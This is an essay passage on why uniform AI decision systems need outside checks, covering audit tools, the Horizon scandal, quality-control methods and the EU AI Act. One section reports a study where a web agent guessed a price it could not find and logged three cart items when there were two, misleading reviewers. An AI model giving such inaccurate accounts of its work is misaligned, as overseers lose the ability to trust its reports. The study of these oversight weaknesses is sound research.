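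The choice of baseline also affects a result about forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, a range from earlier research. But two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on whether each event happened. A fair comparison would need human errors on the same questions. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, although the test was too small to rule it out.

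Shared training data is one likely reason for different models to make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses what happens when a small group of qualified people is missing from the data. If the group makes up one in every 1,000 applicants, a training set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing nobody from it. If five firms train on the same set and it lacks the group, all five models may reject the group's members while remaining accurate overall. If each firm collects its own 1,000 records, the chance that all five sets lack the group is 0.7%. Retraining on the same data can help when a model's error came from chance in the training process, but not when the data contains no information about the group.

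### Automated peer review

Scientific conferences traditionally send each paper to several experts because different experts notice different things. Organizers short of reviewers have begun to try AI, which led to a dispute in 2026 about whether its consistency is an advantage. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. A detection program had classified 21% of the reviews as written entirely by AI.

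AI reviews of different papers were slightly more similar to each other than the other reviews were, scoring 0.486 against 0.467 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The difference was larger when the researchers had AI systems review 60 of the papers. Those systems' reviews of the same paper scored 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the conference's human reviews. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in even 1% of the human reviews.

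The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores are noisy, as an experiment at another conference in 2021 showed, and noise alone would lower the second correlation, so it doesn't prove that the AI reviewers were wrong. Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. But committees use reviewers' scores to decide what to accept, so acceptance is not an independent measure of quality.

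In one test, a language model rewrote papers without adding any new science, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. A committee comparing AI reviews with each other would be unlikely to notice an error like this, because it pushes the scores in the same direction.

Supporters of AI reviews can point to AAAI 2026, another large conference, which provided them alongside human reviews. Baumann and colleagues report that participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to make technical errors, and saw them as complementing human reviews, not replacing them. That view makes sense because one AI review added to several human ones can expose errors that the humans share, while a panel of only AI reviewers is more likely to agree on the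 same mistake.

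## Auditability: what a complete record does and does not check

When decisions are uniform, an office can't count on disagreement to expose its errors, so it depends more on its records. Better records are also a reason to adopt AI. A clerk may leave two lines of notes on a claim, while software can store every input, every step and the time of each.

A record helps correct an error only if the record exists, someone reads it, and reading it would reveal the error. AI makes records easy to keep, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to read them or make the errors visible to those who do.

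### A correct log of a wrong decision

Suppose a benefits office uses software that reads a claimant's payslip, works out their monthly income and calculates the payment. One payslip shows 1,200 dollars for four weeks' work, and the software treats it as a month's pay. A year contains 13 four-week periods, so the claimant earns 1,300 dollars a month on average. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income, the office overpays by 50 dollars a month.

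The log has an entry for each step, and the arithmetic is right. An auditor who compares the log with the office's procedure will find that the software followed every step. Running the claim again produces the same wrong payment. To find the error, the auditor has to open the payslip and look at the dates.

The share of errors an office finds through its records is the share of decisions it records, times the share of those records staff read, times the share of errors readers spot. If those are 60%, 5% and 40%, the office finds 1.2% of its errors. Recording every decision raises that to only 2%.

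If the software makes the same mistake on every four-weekly payslip, the office has to find it only once. Reading ten affected files, each with an independent 40% chance of revealing the mistake, would expose it more than 99% of the time. But if the files leave out the payslip's dates, staff could read 10,000 of them and find nothing. When a system is uniform, what its records contain can therefore matter more than how many of them people read.

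### Examining every transaction

The case for adopting AI for auditability is strongest where people could only examine a sample. A call-centre supervisor has time to listen to a few of each employee's calls, while software can transcribe and search all of them. An organization that stores the inputs can also rerun old cases after it corrects a fault. The forensic laboratories that used STRmix reran thousands of DNA calculations this way and could identify the few that needed attention.

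Financial auditing has gone furthest in this direction. To check whether a company's accounts are materially correct, auditors have traditionally tested only some of its transactions. According to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025), KPMG has an AI tool that scores millions of entries and flags anomalies for its auditors.

An invented example shows how much this can help. A company's ledger has a million entries, 20 of them false, and the auditors have time to investigate 200. If they choose the 200 at random, they have a 0.4% chance of including a false one. Suppose a tool scores the whole ledger and flags 90% of the false entries and 1% of the genuine ones. It flags about 10,018 entries, 18 of them false. If the auditors choose their 200 at random from the flagged entries, their chance of including a false one rises to about 30%.

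That is a large improvement, although the comparison slightly overstates the tool's benefit, since auditors don't normally choose entries purely at random. There is still a 70% chance that they investigate no false entry, and two of the false entries looked so ordinary that the tool never flagged them. Yet the firm could truthfully tell its client that it had examined every transaction, even though people examined only 200 of the million entries.

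The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), makes a similar point in its guidance for audit firms. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) notes that AI procedures may cover entire populations of transactions but tell auditors less about each item than traditional testing would. Under the guidance, a firm may still reasonably use such a procedure, and accept a higher risk of faulty outputs, if it reduces the overall risk of a bad audit by much more than the alternatives would.

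The guidance also warns that auditors can misread what an output covers. In its example, a tool searches a set of contracts for leases and summarizes the ones it finds. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts and doesn't check them for other obligations that should appear in the accounts, so the audit is deficient even though the tool's output is correct.

### What the largest audit firms measured

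When the FRC asked, the largest UK audit firms had not formally tried to find out whether examining everything leads to better audits. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) covers automated tools at BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. Some of these tools use machine learning to find unusual patterns in all of a company's journal entries or sales. The firms described their practices in 2024, and the FRC published its findings in June 2025.

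All six firms tested their tools before releasing them, for instance by comparing a tool's output with what they expected. But none formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences, and one firm compared usage with targets. A firm could therefore show that a tool worked as designed and that its auditors used it, but not that it helped them find more errors in companies' accounts.

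The tools may still have helped, but their effect is hard to measure because a firm rarely learns about an error it missed. The firms told the FRC they wanted to develop this kind of monitoring, and some may have done so since.

Most of the firms retested a tool only when someone changed it, though one required a new test at least every three years. Without such a deadline, a firm could miss that an unchanged tool has become less accurate because the companies it examines have changed how they do business.

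The FRC's guidance on generative AI followed in March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first from any audit regulator, says it was not a response to poor audits, and stresses that human auditors remain accountable. The guidance allows lighter review of a tool that consistently produces high-quality outputs in testing, if staff know how to use it, so lighter review depends on accuracy as well as consistency.

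The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026 some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write audit documentation. If the same tool does the work and documents it, a mistake in the work may reappear in the documentation, and a reviewer would take the match as confirmation.

The review also suggests that examining every entry would do little to fix the most common weakness in audits. The FRC inspected 116 audits in 2025/26 and found fault with the work on impairment in 49% of the inspections that covered it, the highest share of any area it lists. Impairment means reducing the recorded value of an asset, such as a factory, that is no longer worth what the accounts say. Usually, the auditors had not sufficiently evaluated or challenged the assumptions behind the company's valuation. Those assumptions concern the future, so a complete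 ledger of past transactions can't show whether they are right. Inspectors also reviewed journal entry testing on many audits, and it was not among the areas with the most significant findings.

### People reading an AI agent's log

Even when a record contains the evidence of an error, its readers may miss it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, an AI agent that carries out tasks on the web and shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

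In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza ended with the wrong result, as did 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

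The failed pizza order shows a different problem, which is that the log itself can be wrong. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the log listed three items in the shopping cart, but the cart contained two. The participant read the log and believed it, and could have found the mistake only by checking the cart, however carefully they read the log.

In the second study, the researchers summarized finished tasks in three ways and asked participants whether the agent's answer was correct. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of the three. With a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and the assumptions the agent had made, they recognized 65%, the highest rate. Each format had its own tasks, so some of the gap may come from easier questions. But participants' explanations also suggest that the format mattered.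 When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An auditor who checks the benefits software's log against the procedure makes the same mistake.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the log and linked each item to its evidence. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log, and two answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages and averages.

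| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People who spotted an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but participants accepted just as many wrong answers as before and were much more confident in them. With the ordinary log, participants felt less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so an employer could have sent the doubtful cases to a second reviewer. That difference disappeared with the new display.

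With so few participants, these differences could change a lot in a larger study. Participants could also use the web freely, and many simply did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real advantage of the new display, though several said they wouldn't take that much trouble in everyday life. The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. It repeated the claims in the agent's log, so it showed a green tick when the agent wrongly reported that a requirement was met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that listing and summarizing an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

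### The Post Office's Horizon system

The most serious British case of people trusting a faulty record involved ordinary accounting software, not AI. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, a system from the company that became Fujitsu Services, to keep its branch accounts. Sub-postmasters, who run many of the branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall the Post Office held them responsible for.

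A shortfall is the amount by which the money in a branch falls below what its accounts show. If software records a 1,000-pound deposit twice, the accounts will show 1,000 pounds too much, and the branch will seem to have lost it. Faults in Horizon created shortfalls when no money was missing, and the Post Office treated them as evidence of theft or false accounting. *When Computer Says No* (Clapton, 2024) reports that the scandal led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 900 sub-postmasters.

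The Post Office's Horizon software kept detailed records, and investigators and courts relied on them. But the error was in the accounts, so reading them only seemed to confirm the loss. To show that the accounts were wrong, a sub-postmaster needed information about faults in the software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* recounts that the Post Office failed to disclose it.

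### The presumption that computers work

The repeal of section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made the sub-postmasters' position harder. That section had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly and that it had been working properly, or that any faults had not affected its output. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records the argument that the repeal in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases.

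Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Post Office had argued for this change in the law in 1999, according to Solicitors Journal. In *Computer says guilty*, Green (2023) explains that the presumption meant a court could accept a shortfall in the computer's records as real unless the defendant showed that the computer was at fault.

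A defendant can rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system. A sub-postmaster could see that the accounts didn't match the till, but not why.

It's unclear how much of the injustice the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case involving a sub-postmaster in which anyone quoted it. According to DIGIT, the government has blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and no rule about computers can stop someone from misleading a court. But both the presumption and these failures could have contributed. If the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon worked, hiding the faults would have been harder, because staying silent would not have been enough.

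The presumption also saves a great deal of court time, because prosecutors don't have to prove in every case that each computer worked. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that they use evidence from software in everything from complex fraud to common driving offences. A reform therefore has to separate routine evidence from evidence that someone has good reason to dispute.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the law in January 2025. In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. Courts would have had to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable, unless nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. Baroness Chakrabarti, who proposed the amendment, withdrew it after discussions with the minister. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had the impression that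 the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases.

The presumption was still in force after that debate. Arbuthnot said the minister's own comparison showed stricter requirements abroad. Germany, for example, requires systems to meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output. Baroness Kidron asked how people would challenge a computer's error under any new process if they couldn't get proper access to the system. Lord Beamish described a similar dispute over Capture, an earlier Post Office program that did not even run on a network. Parallel Parliament also records that the first appeal over Capture was on its way to court and that the Post Office was opposing it.

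### Checking procedures in place of results

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, gives a general explanation of how auditing can miss its purpose. Auditors can't watch everything a large organization does, so they examine the controls it uses to check itself. The organization then has a reason to build controls that leave good evidence, whether or not they improve the work. An audit can succeed because all the controls are in place, yet give outsiders little information about whether the work is any good.

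Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. The paperwork may become separate from the work, with staff filling in forms for the auditor and otherwise carrying on as before. Or the work may change to suit the audit. For example, if a call centre scores its staff on reading out a required sentence, they may read it on every call without giving better advice. Power also observed that when audits fail, people tend to demand more auditing instead of asking whether it works.

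The FRC's experience supports part of this argument. The regulator now puts more emphasis on audit firms' systems for managing quality. Its review for 2026 reports that most of the largest firms keep improving these systems, but that this does not always lead to consistently good audits. The FRC knows this because it still inspects individual audits. An auditor can check procedures and still avoid Power's trap, as long as someone also checks a sample of the results.

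AI could weaken the premise of Power's argument, since a tool can examine every transaction and auditors no longer have to settle for examining controls. But then they have to trust the tool, and they do so largely because it is certified, which is itself a control. The largest UK firms had detailed procedures for certifying their tools but no formal measure of how the tools affected audit quality, which is very close to what Power described.

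Power doesn't say how often procedures displace results, and his argument is hard to test. Checking that staff followed a procedure can also be worth the effort. If an office knows that payments are correct far more often when staff compare the payslip with bank statements, a log of that comparison is useful evidence that a payment is correct. The log stops being useful if staff start ticking the box without looking at the documents.

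### What records make possible

Defenders of record-keeping can reply that nobody could have proved these failures without records. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could tell that the agent's log was wrong because they could compare it with the shopping cart. When sub-postmasters won their High Court case against the Post Office in 2019, the evidence against Horizon included Fujitsu's own logs of known errors. A sub-postmaster who kept the branch's accounts from memory might never have faced a false computer record, but would also have had nothing to disprove an accusation.

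The reply is right, and it shows which records matter most. The sub-postmasters needed the supplier's fault logs, and the auditor in the benefits office needs the payslip. A longer log of the software's steps would have helped neither. An organization that wants its records to expose errors should keep the original inputs, a history of faults and changes, and whatever it later learns about the correct answer. Copies of the software's reasoning are a weaker substitute, partly because a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

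It also matters who can read the records. The sub-postmasters had good reason to look for faults in Horizon but couldn't see the evidence. The Post Office could demand that evidence from its supplier but had little to gain from finding faults. An employer that adopts AI to get better records faces the same conflict on a smaller scale if only the managers who chose the system can read those records.

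## Checks suited to consistent systems, and what the law asks for

An office with good records still has to decide which cases to check and what to compare them with. Clinical laboratories and factories have faced the same decision for decades, because they also run processes that give nearly the same result every time. They test the process on cases whose answers they already know, and they usually check only some of its ordinary output, increasing or reducing the checks depending on recent results.

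### Control samples

A hospital laboratory may measure glucose in hundreds of blood samples a day, and a doctor who receives one result can't tell whether the machine is reading 5% too high. Staff therefore regularly test the machine with a control sample whose glucose level they know.

Suppose the known level is 100 units and repeated measurements have a standard deviation of 2. A reading of 101 is unremarkable, and a reading of 110 means something is wrong. A reading of 104.5 is harder to interpret, because about one in 20 readings falls more than two standard deviations from the average by chance. A laboratory that stopped work after every such reading would often stop when nothing was wrong.

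In 1981 James Westgard and colleagues proposed a set of rules for this problem that laboratories still use widely. Under these rules, a single reading more than two standard deviations from the mean is only a warning to look for the patterns below.

| Pattern in the control readings | Example | Error it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One reading more than 3 standard deviations out | 107 | Usually random |
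| Two readings in one run, more than 2 standard deviations out in opposite directions | 105 and 95 | Random |
| Two in a row more than 2 standard deviations out in the same direction | 104.5, 105 | Systematic |
| Four in a row more than 1 standard deviation out in the same direction | 103, 102.5, 104, 103 | Systematic |
| Ten in a row on the same side of the known level | Ten readings between 100 and 102 | Systematic |

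Every reading in the last row looks fine by itself, but ten consecutive readings would fall on the same side by chance only about once in 500 times. The type of error also helps staff find the cause, because an air bubble can spoil a single reading, while a bad calibration shifts all of them.

An organization could check AI the same way. The benefits office might keep 50 old claims that specialists have worked out by hand, and run them through its system every morning. If the system is a fixed formula, the office needs no statistics, because any changed answer means someone has changed the system. A language model's answers may vary even when nobody has changed it, so the office would need something like Westgard's rules to distinguish the effect of an update from ordinary variation. On the first morning, these claims would have exposed the model that overpaid everyone by about 6 dollars.

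That works only if the known answers come from outside the system being checked. Laboratories often set the expected level of a control from their own machine's first 20 or so measurements, which reveals later changes but not an error that was there from the start. An office that used its system's early answers as the standard would miss the same kind of error, such as North Staffordshire's radiation error, which began with the new computer. Laboratories guard against this by joining schemes in which an outside body sends the same sample to many of them and compares the results. Even then, a laboratory compared only with users of the same make of machine won't discover a fault that all those machines share.

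Control samples also cover only the kinds of case someone thought to include. If none of the 50 claims comes from a self-employed person, the office could underpay every self-employed claimant and still pass the test each morning. The office can at least add a control claim whenever it finds an error, so the same fault can't return unnoticed.

### Acceptance sampling

Factories use acceptance sampling to judge a delivery without examining every item. A buyer might test 125 bolts from each lot of 2,000 and accept the lot if no more than three are defective. Under this plan, the buyer accepts about 96% of lots in which 1% of the bolts are defective, but only 12% of lots in which 5% are.

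How much a buyer inspects depends on the supplier's record. Under the international standard ISO 2859-1, which descends from US military purchasing rules, the buyer switches to stricter inspection after rejecting two of five consecutive lots and returns to normal inspection after accepting five in a row. After a long run of good lots from a steady process, the buyer can inspect smaller samples until a lot is rejected. If lots keep failing under strict inspection, the buyer stops accepting them until the supplier has fixed the problem.

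An office could treat each week's decisions as one lot. Under rules like the factory's, the Home Office could not have cut its checks on asylum summaries so sharply after the pilot unless it considered a 9% failure rate acceptable.

The method finds common errors reliably but often misses rare ones. If a fault affects one claim in 1,000, a sample of 125 has only about a 12% chance of including an affected claim. Even if it did, the plan above would accept the lot, since it tolerates three defects. Tolerating a few defects is reasonable for bolts, where one bad item may be due to chance. In a uniform system, one wrong claim may mean that the system gets every similar claim wrong, so the office should find out why each error happened even when the total is low. It should also draw separate samples from small groups of claimants, because a single random sample would include very few of them.

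### Planted errors

Sampling works only if the person examining the sample notices its errors, and people who review a dependable system often don't. An employer can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport security software sometimes adds the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then reports whether the screener caught it.

Suppose the benefits office plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 40, or 80%. If they also catch 24 real errors in the same files, the files probably contain about 30, and the reviewers missed about 6. This assumes the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones. If reviewers catch only 40% of real errors, the files contain 60 and the reviewers missed 36. People tend to plant mistakes they already know about, so the first estimate is probably too optimistic.

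Planting errors also gives reviewers a reason to check. In the earlier checking model, a reviewer shouldn't check when 0.5% of drafts contain errors. If the employer plants errors in another 2% and penalizes missing a planted error as heavily as missing a real one, the reviewer's best checking time rises to 5.4 minutes a draft. But that checking prevents real losses worth only about 2 minutes. The employer would do better to have reviewers check only a sample of drafts and to plant errors in that sample. It also has to remove every planted error before the decision takes effect.

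### A second method, and the people affected

Planted errors test the reviewers but don't reveal faults in the system. An office can look for errors that the system makes every time by working out some cases another way. A clerk who calculated 100 claims from the original payslips, without seeing the system's figures, would have a good chance of noticing that some payslips covered four weeks instead of a month.

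US states already do something similar for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poorer households buy food. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how state auditors draw a random sample of households every month, re-examine their files, interview the households again and collect new information. The interviews can reveal a job that a household never reported, which recalculating from the same file could not.

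In the 2024 fiscal year, however, the official error rate counted only payments that were wrong by more than 56 dollars. A model that overpaid every household by 6 dollars would therefore have an error rate of zero. An office that uses such a threshold should also average all overpayments and underpayments, including small ones.

Appeals bring in information that auditors lack, because claimants know their own rent and wages. When a system is uniform, one successful appeal can also lead to many corrections, since the office can search for every claim with the same feature and correct them all.

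But appeals come almost entirely from people who lost and know it. Suppose a system underpays 100 claimants by 50 dollars each and overpays another 100 by the same amount. If 10% of the underpaid claimants appeal and none of the overpaid ones do, the office learns of ten errors, all underpayments, and might wrongly conclude that the system is too strict on average. A job applicant who never learns why an AI interviewer failed them may have nothing specific to appeal. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that a system makes few errors.

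### How many clean audits justify less review

If a share *p* of a system's decisions are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3% and *n* is 100, that chance is just under 5%, so 100 audits without an error make an error rate above 3% hard to believe. More generally, the chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* audits without an error support, at 95% confidence, an error rate no higher than that.

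This rule applies to the review stages of a pilot in Utah, where software from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments to adults based on a questionnaire and a face scan. The company's stated aim is easier access to care, so this is not a case of adopting AI for consistency, but few organizations have published such a clear schedule for reducing review.

In a Utah pilot of AI prescribing, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the second stage, with 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards. After that, doctors review a sample each week. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's slightly different version, in which two doctors independently approve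 each of the first prescriptions and the final sample is 10% a month. Doctors also review every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

If the doctors find no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule supports an error rate of at most about 3%. If they find none in the first 500, that limit falls to 0.6%.

According to the company, the pilot can move to the next stage with written approval from the state, no serious adverse events and 95% agreement with doctors, so some disagreement is allowed. The rule of three applies directly only to the adverse events. Seeing none in 500 patients would still be compatible with a true rate of 1 in 167, which would be alarming for an acne cream. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no serious adverse events. The case for the pilot's safety therefore rests mostly on what doctors already know about these treatments.

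Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would meet the 95% target, but the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%. With 25 disagreements in 500 cases, it could be about 7%. Agreement also doesn't show that the software is right, since doctors disagree with each other and may be more inclined to accept a treatment after seeing the software recommend it.

Even when auditors find no errors, the 3/*n* limit holds only if they catch every error that occurs. If they catch half, the limit doubles to 6% after 100 patients and 1.2% after 500. Planting errors would give an estimate of the share they catch.

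A good overall record can also hide a problem in a small group. If 2% of patients have a skin condition that confuses the software, 500 patients will include only about ten of them, and ten correct prescriptions are compatible with an error rate of 26% in that group. An earlier Utah pilot, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, handles this better. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew that class by itself, so a good record with common drugs can't earn lighter review for rare ones. (By the rule, 250 clean reviews support an error rate of at most 1.2%.)

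The rule also assumes that the system and its cases stay the same. If an update to the acne software made 2% of its prescriptions wrong, a monthly sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one error, compared with 33% for a sample of 20. A 10% sample is therefore a much stronger check for a service with 1,000 patients a month than for one with 200, and a small service may need to check a larger share. After a major update, it makes sense to start counting again.

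Someone still has to want to find the errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical harm that the software causes. The company therefore has some reason to check carefully, since it could have to pay for errors it misses.

### When AI checks the caseworkers

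AI can also do the checking. The US government has long paid for all SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay part of the cost. Some states therefore have an experienced employee check certain cases before the first payment. Chohlas-Wood used 2024 audit records from 48 states and Washington, DC, to simulate how AI might help.

In the simulation, a language model compares a household's documents with the caseworker's entries and flags possible mistakes for a reviewer. It can catch a wage mistyped from a payslip, but not another job the household never mentioned. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags would be right. A reviewer takes five minutes to check a flag and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged.

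In an ordinary review, the reviewer works without flags, spends ten minutes on each part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting whatever is wrong there. In the combined approach, reviewers check all the flags first, then do ordinary reviews of cases without flags, starting with those a statistical model rates most likely to contain errors.

The table shows how many of the 27 states (counting Washington, DC) with error rates of 6% or more could get below that level.

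| Assumption about the AI | AI flags alone | Flags plus ordinary review of unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| Flags 80% of visible errors (main assumption) | 19 | 26 |
| Flags 100% of visible errors | 21 | 27 |
| Flags 80%, but of fewer types of error | 14 | 25 |
| Flags 80%, and can also see unreported information | 27 | 27 |

Catching every error visible to the AI brought only two more states below 6%. Making additional types of error visible to it brought another eight below that level. A state that tests its AI only on errors visible in the file could therefore get an excellent score and still miss many errors. Ordinary review partly makes up for this, because a person who questions all of a household's income may discover a job that the documents don't mention.

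In the simulation, however, once reviewers had dealt with the flags in a case, they did not look for anything else in it, which is partly why Washington, DC, narrowly missed the target. When Chohlas-Wood let reviewers also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 got below 6%, although most had to spend more.

Ordinary review guided by the risk model got 25 states below 6% on its own, but it typically cost about seven times as much as the combined approach. That ratio falls to 2.8 if ordinary reviews succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. The bigger uncertainty is whether the AI would work as assumed, because Chohlas-Wood simulated the flags and did not test a language model on real files.

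### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

An organization may not be entirely free to choose how much it checks its AI systems. The EU's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including many that affect hiring, education, asylum and public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The organizations that use them, called deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and authority.

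For most systems, this doesn't mean a person has to review every decision. Control cases and random samples could form a large part of the oversight. But under Article 14, the people overseeing the system should also be able to disregard or reverse an output where appropriate, so an employer that banned all overrides for the sake of consistency would probably have trouble complying. Giving the same answer every time also isn't enough under Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate throughout their use.

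The Act also names automation bias, requiring providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this duty falls on providers, although the bias arises among the deployer's staff and depends partly on their working conditions. They also doubt it would be easy to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a system usually requires knowing the correct answer. Planted errors would help, since the employer knows the correct answer in those cases. Awareness may not achieve much anyway, if Parasuraman and Manzey were right that instructions can't prevent automation bias.

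None of these duties yet applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and public benefits. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the high-risk rules for those uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The new date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law is 2 August 2028.

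### Whether better decisions earn lighter duties

Some AI that organizations buy for quality could fall outside the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts a system with an Annex III use if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, which Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) sets out. Two cover narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. The other two relate more closely to consistency. One covers tools meant to "improve the result of a previously completed human activity", and the other covers tools that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions and are not meant to replace or influence the finished human assessment without proper human review.

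The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from their usual pattern. A school worried about uneven marking could use such a tool under lighter duties than if AI did the marking. The exemption depends on what the tool does, regardless of the school's motive. An employer seeking consistency can therefore benefit from the exemption only if people keep making the decisions, contrary to the argument for replacing them.

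The European Commission reads the exemption narrowly. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. Under the draft, a tool can't qualify if it is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about someone, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains. A firm therefore can't gain the exemption by splitting an AI decision system into small, harmless-looking parts. Adding a human reviewer doesn't make a system exempt either, according to the law firm Freshfields, although the reviewer's role may help show that the tool does only limited or preparatory work. The provider also has to assess the system and document its reasons before selling it or putting it into use, as Hogan Lovells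 notes.

Under the Act, an Annex III system is also always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates things such as their finances or behaviour. If a European benefits agency copied the scheme in the SNAP simulation, its AI flags would probably not be exempt from high-risk status, even though they check work that a caseworker has already done. The caseworker's decision is only preliminary at that point, and the model that scores each household's risk of error would very likely count as profiling.

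A tool that flags unusual decisions uses the usual ones as its standard. If most teachers mark down an unfamiliar dialect, the tool may flag the one teacher who doesn't, and a conscientious reviewer may then change that teacher's fairer marks to match the rest. If the tool is exempt, Article 14 would not require it to help users guard against this. A school can protect itself by having someone re-mark a sample of work, including work the tool did not flag, without seeing the original marks.

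### Fixed models in medicine manufacturing

The EU's draft Annex 22, part of its guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines, makes consistency a condition for using AI in critical tasks. Critical tasks are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these, the draft accepts only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. It says manufacturers should not use generative AI, including language models, for critical tasks, but may use it for less critical ones if qualified staff make sure the output is suitable.

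A rented language model would probably fail the repeatability requirement in any case, even at temperature 0.

The draft requires manufacturers to test a model on data that played no part in its development, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, and manufacturers must monitor its performance and the data it receives for changes. If a manufacturer has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, staff may have to review every output. A manufacturer can therefore reduce human review by testing more, but not just because the model's answers are consistent.

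The Commission consulted on this draft from July to October 2025. A consultation draft doesn't bind manufacturers, and the final wording may differ.
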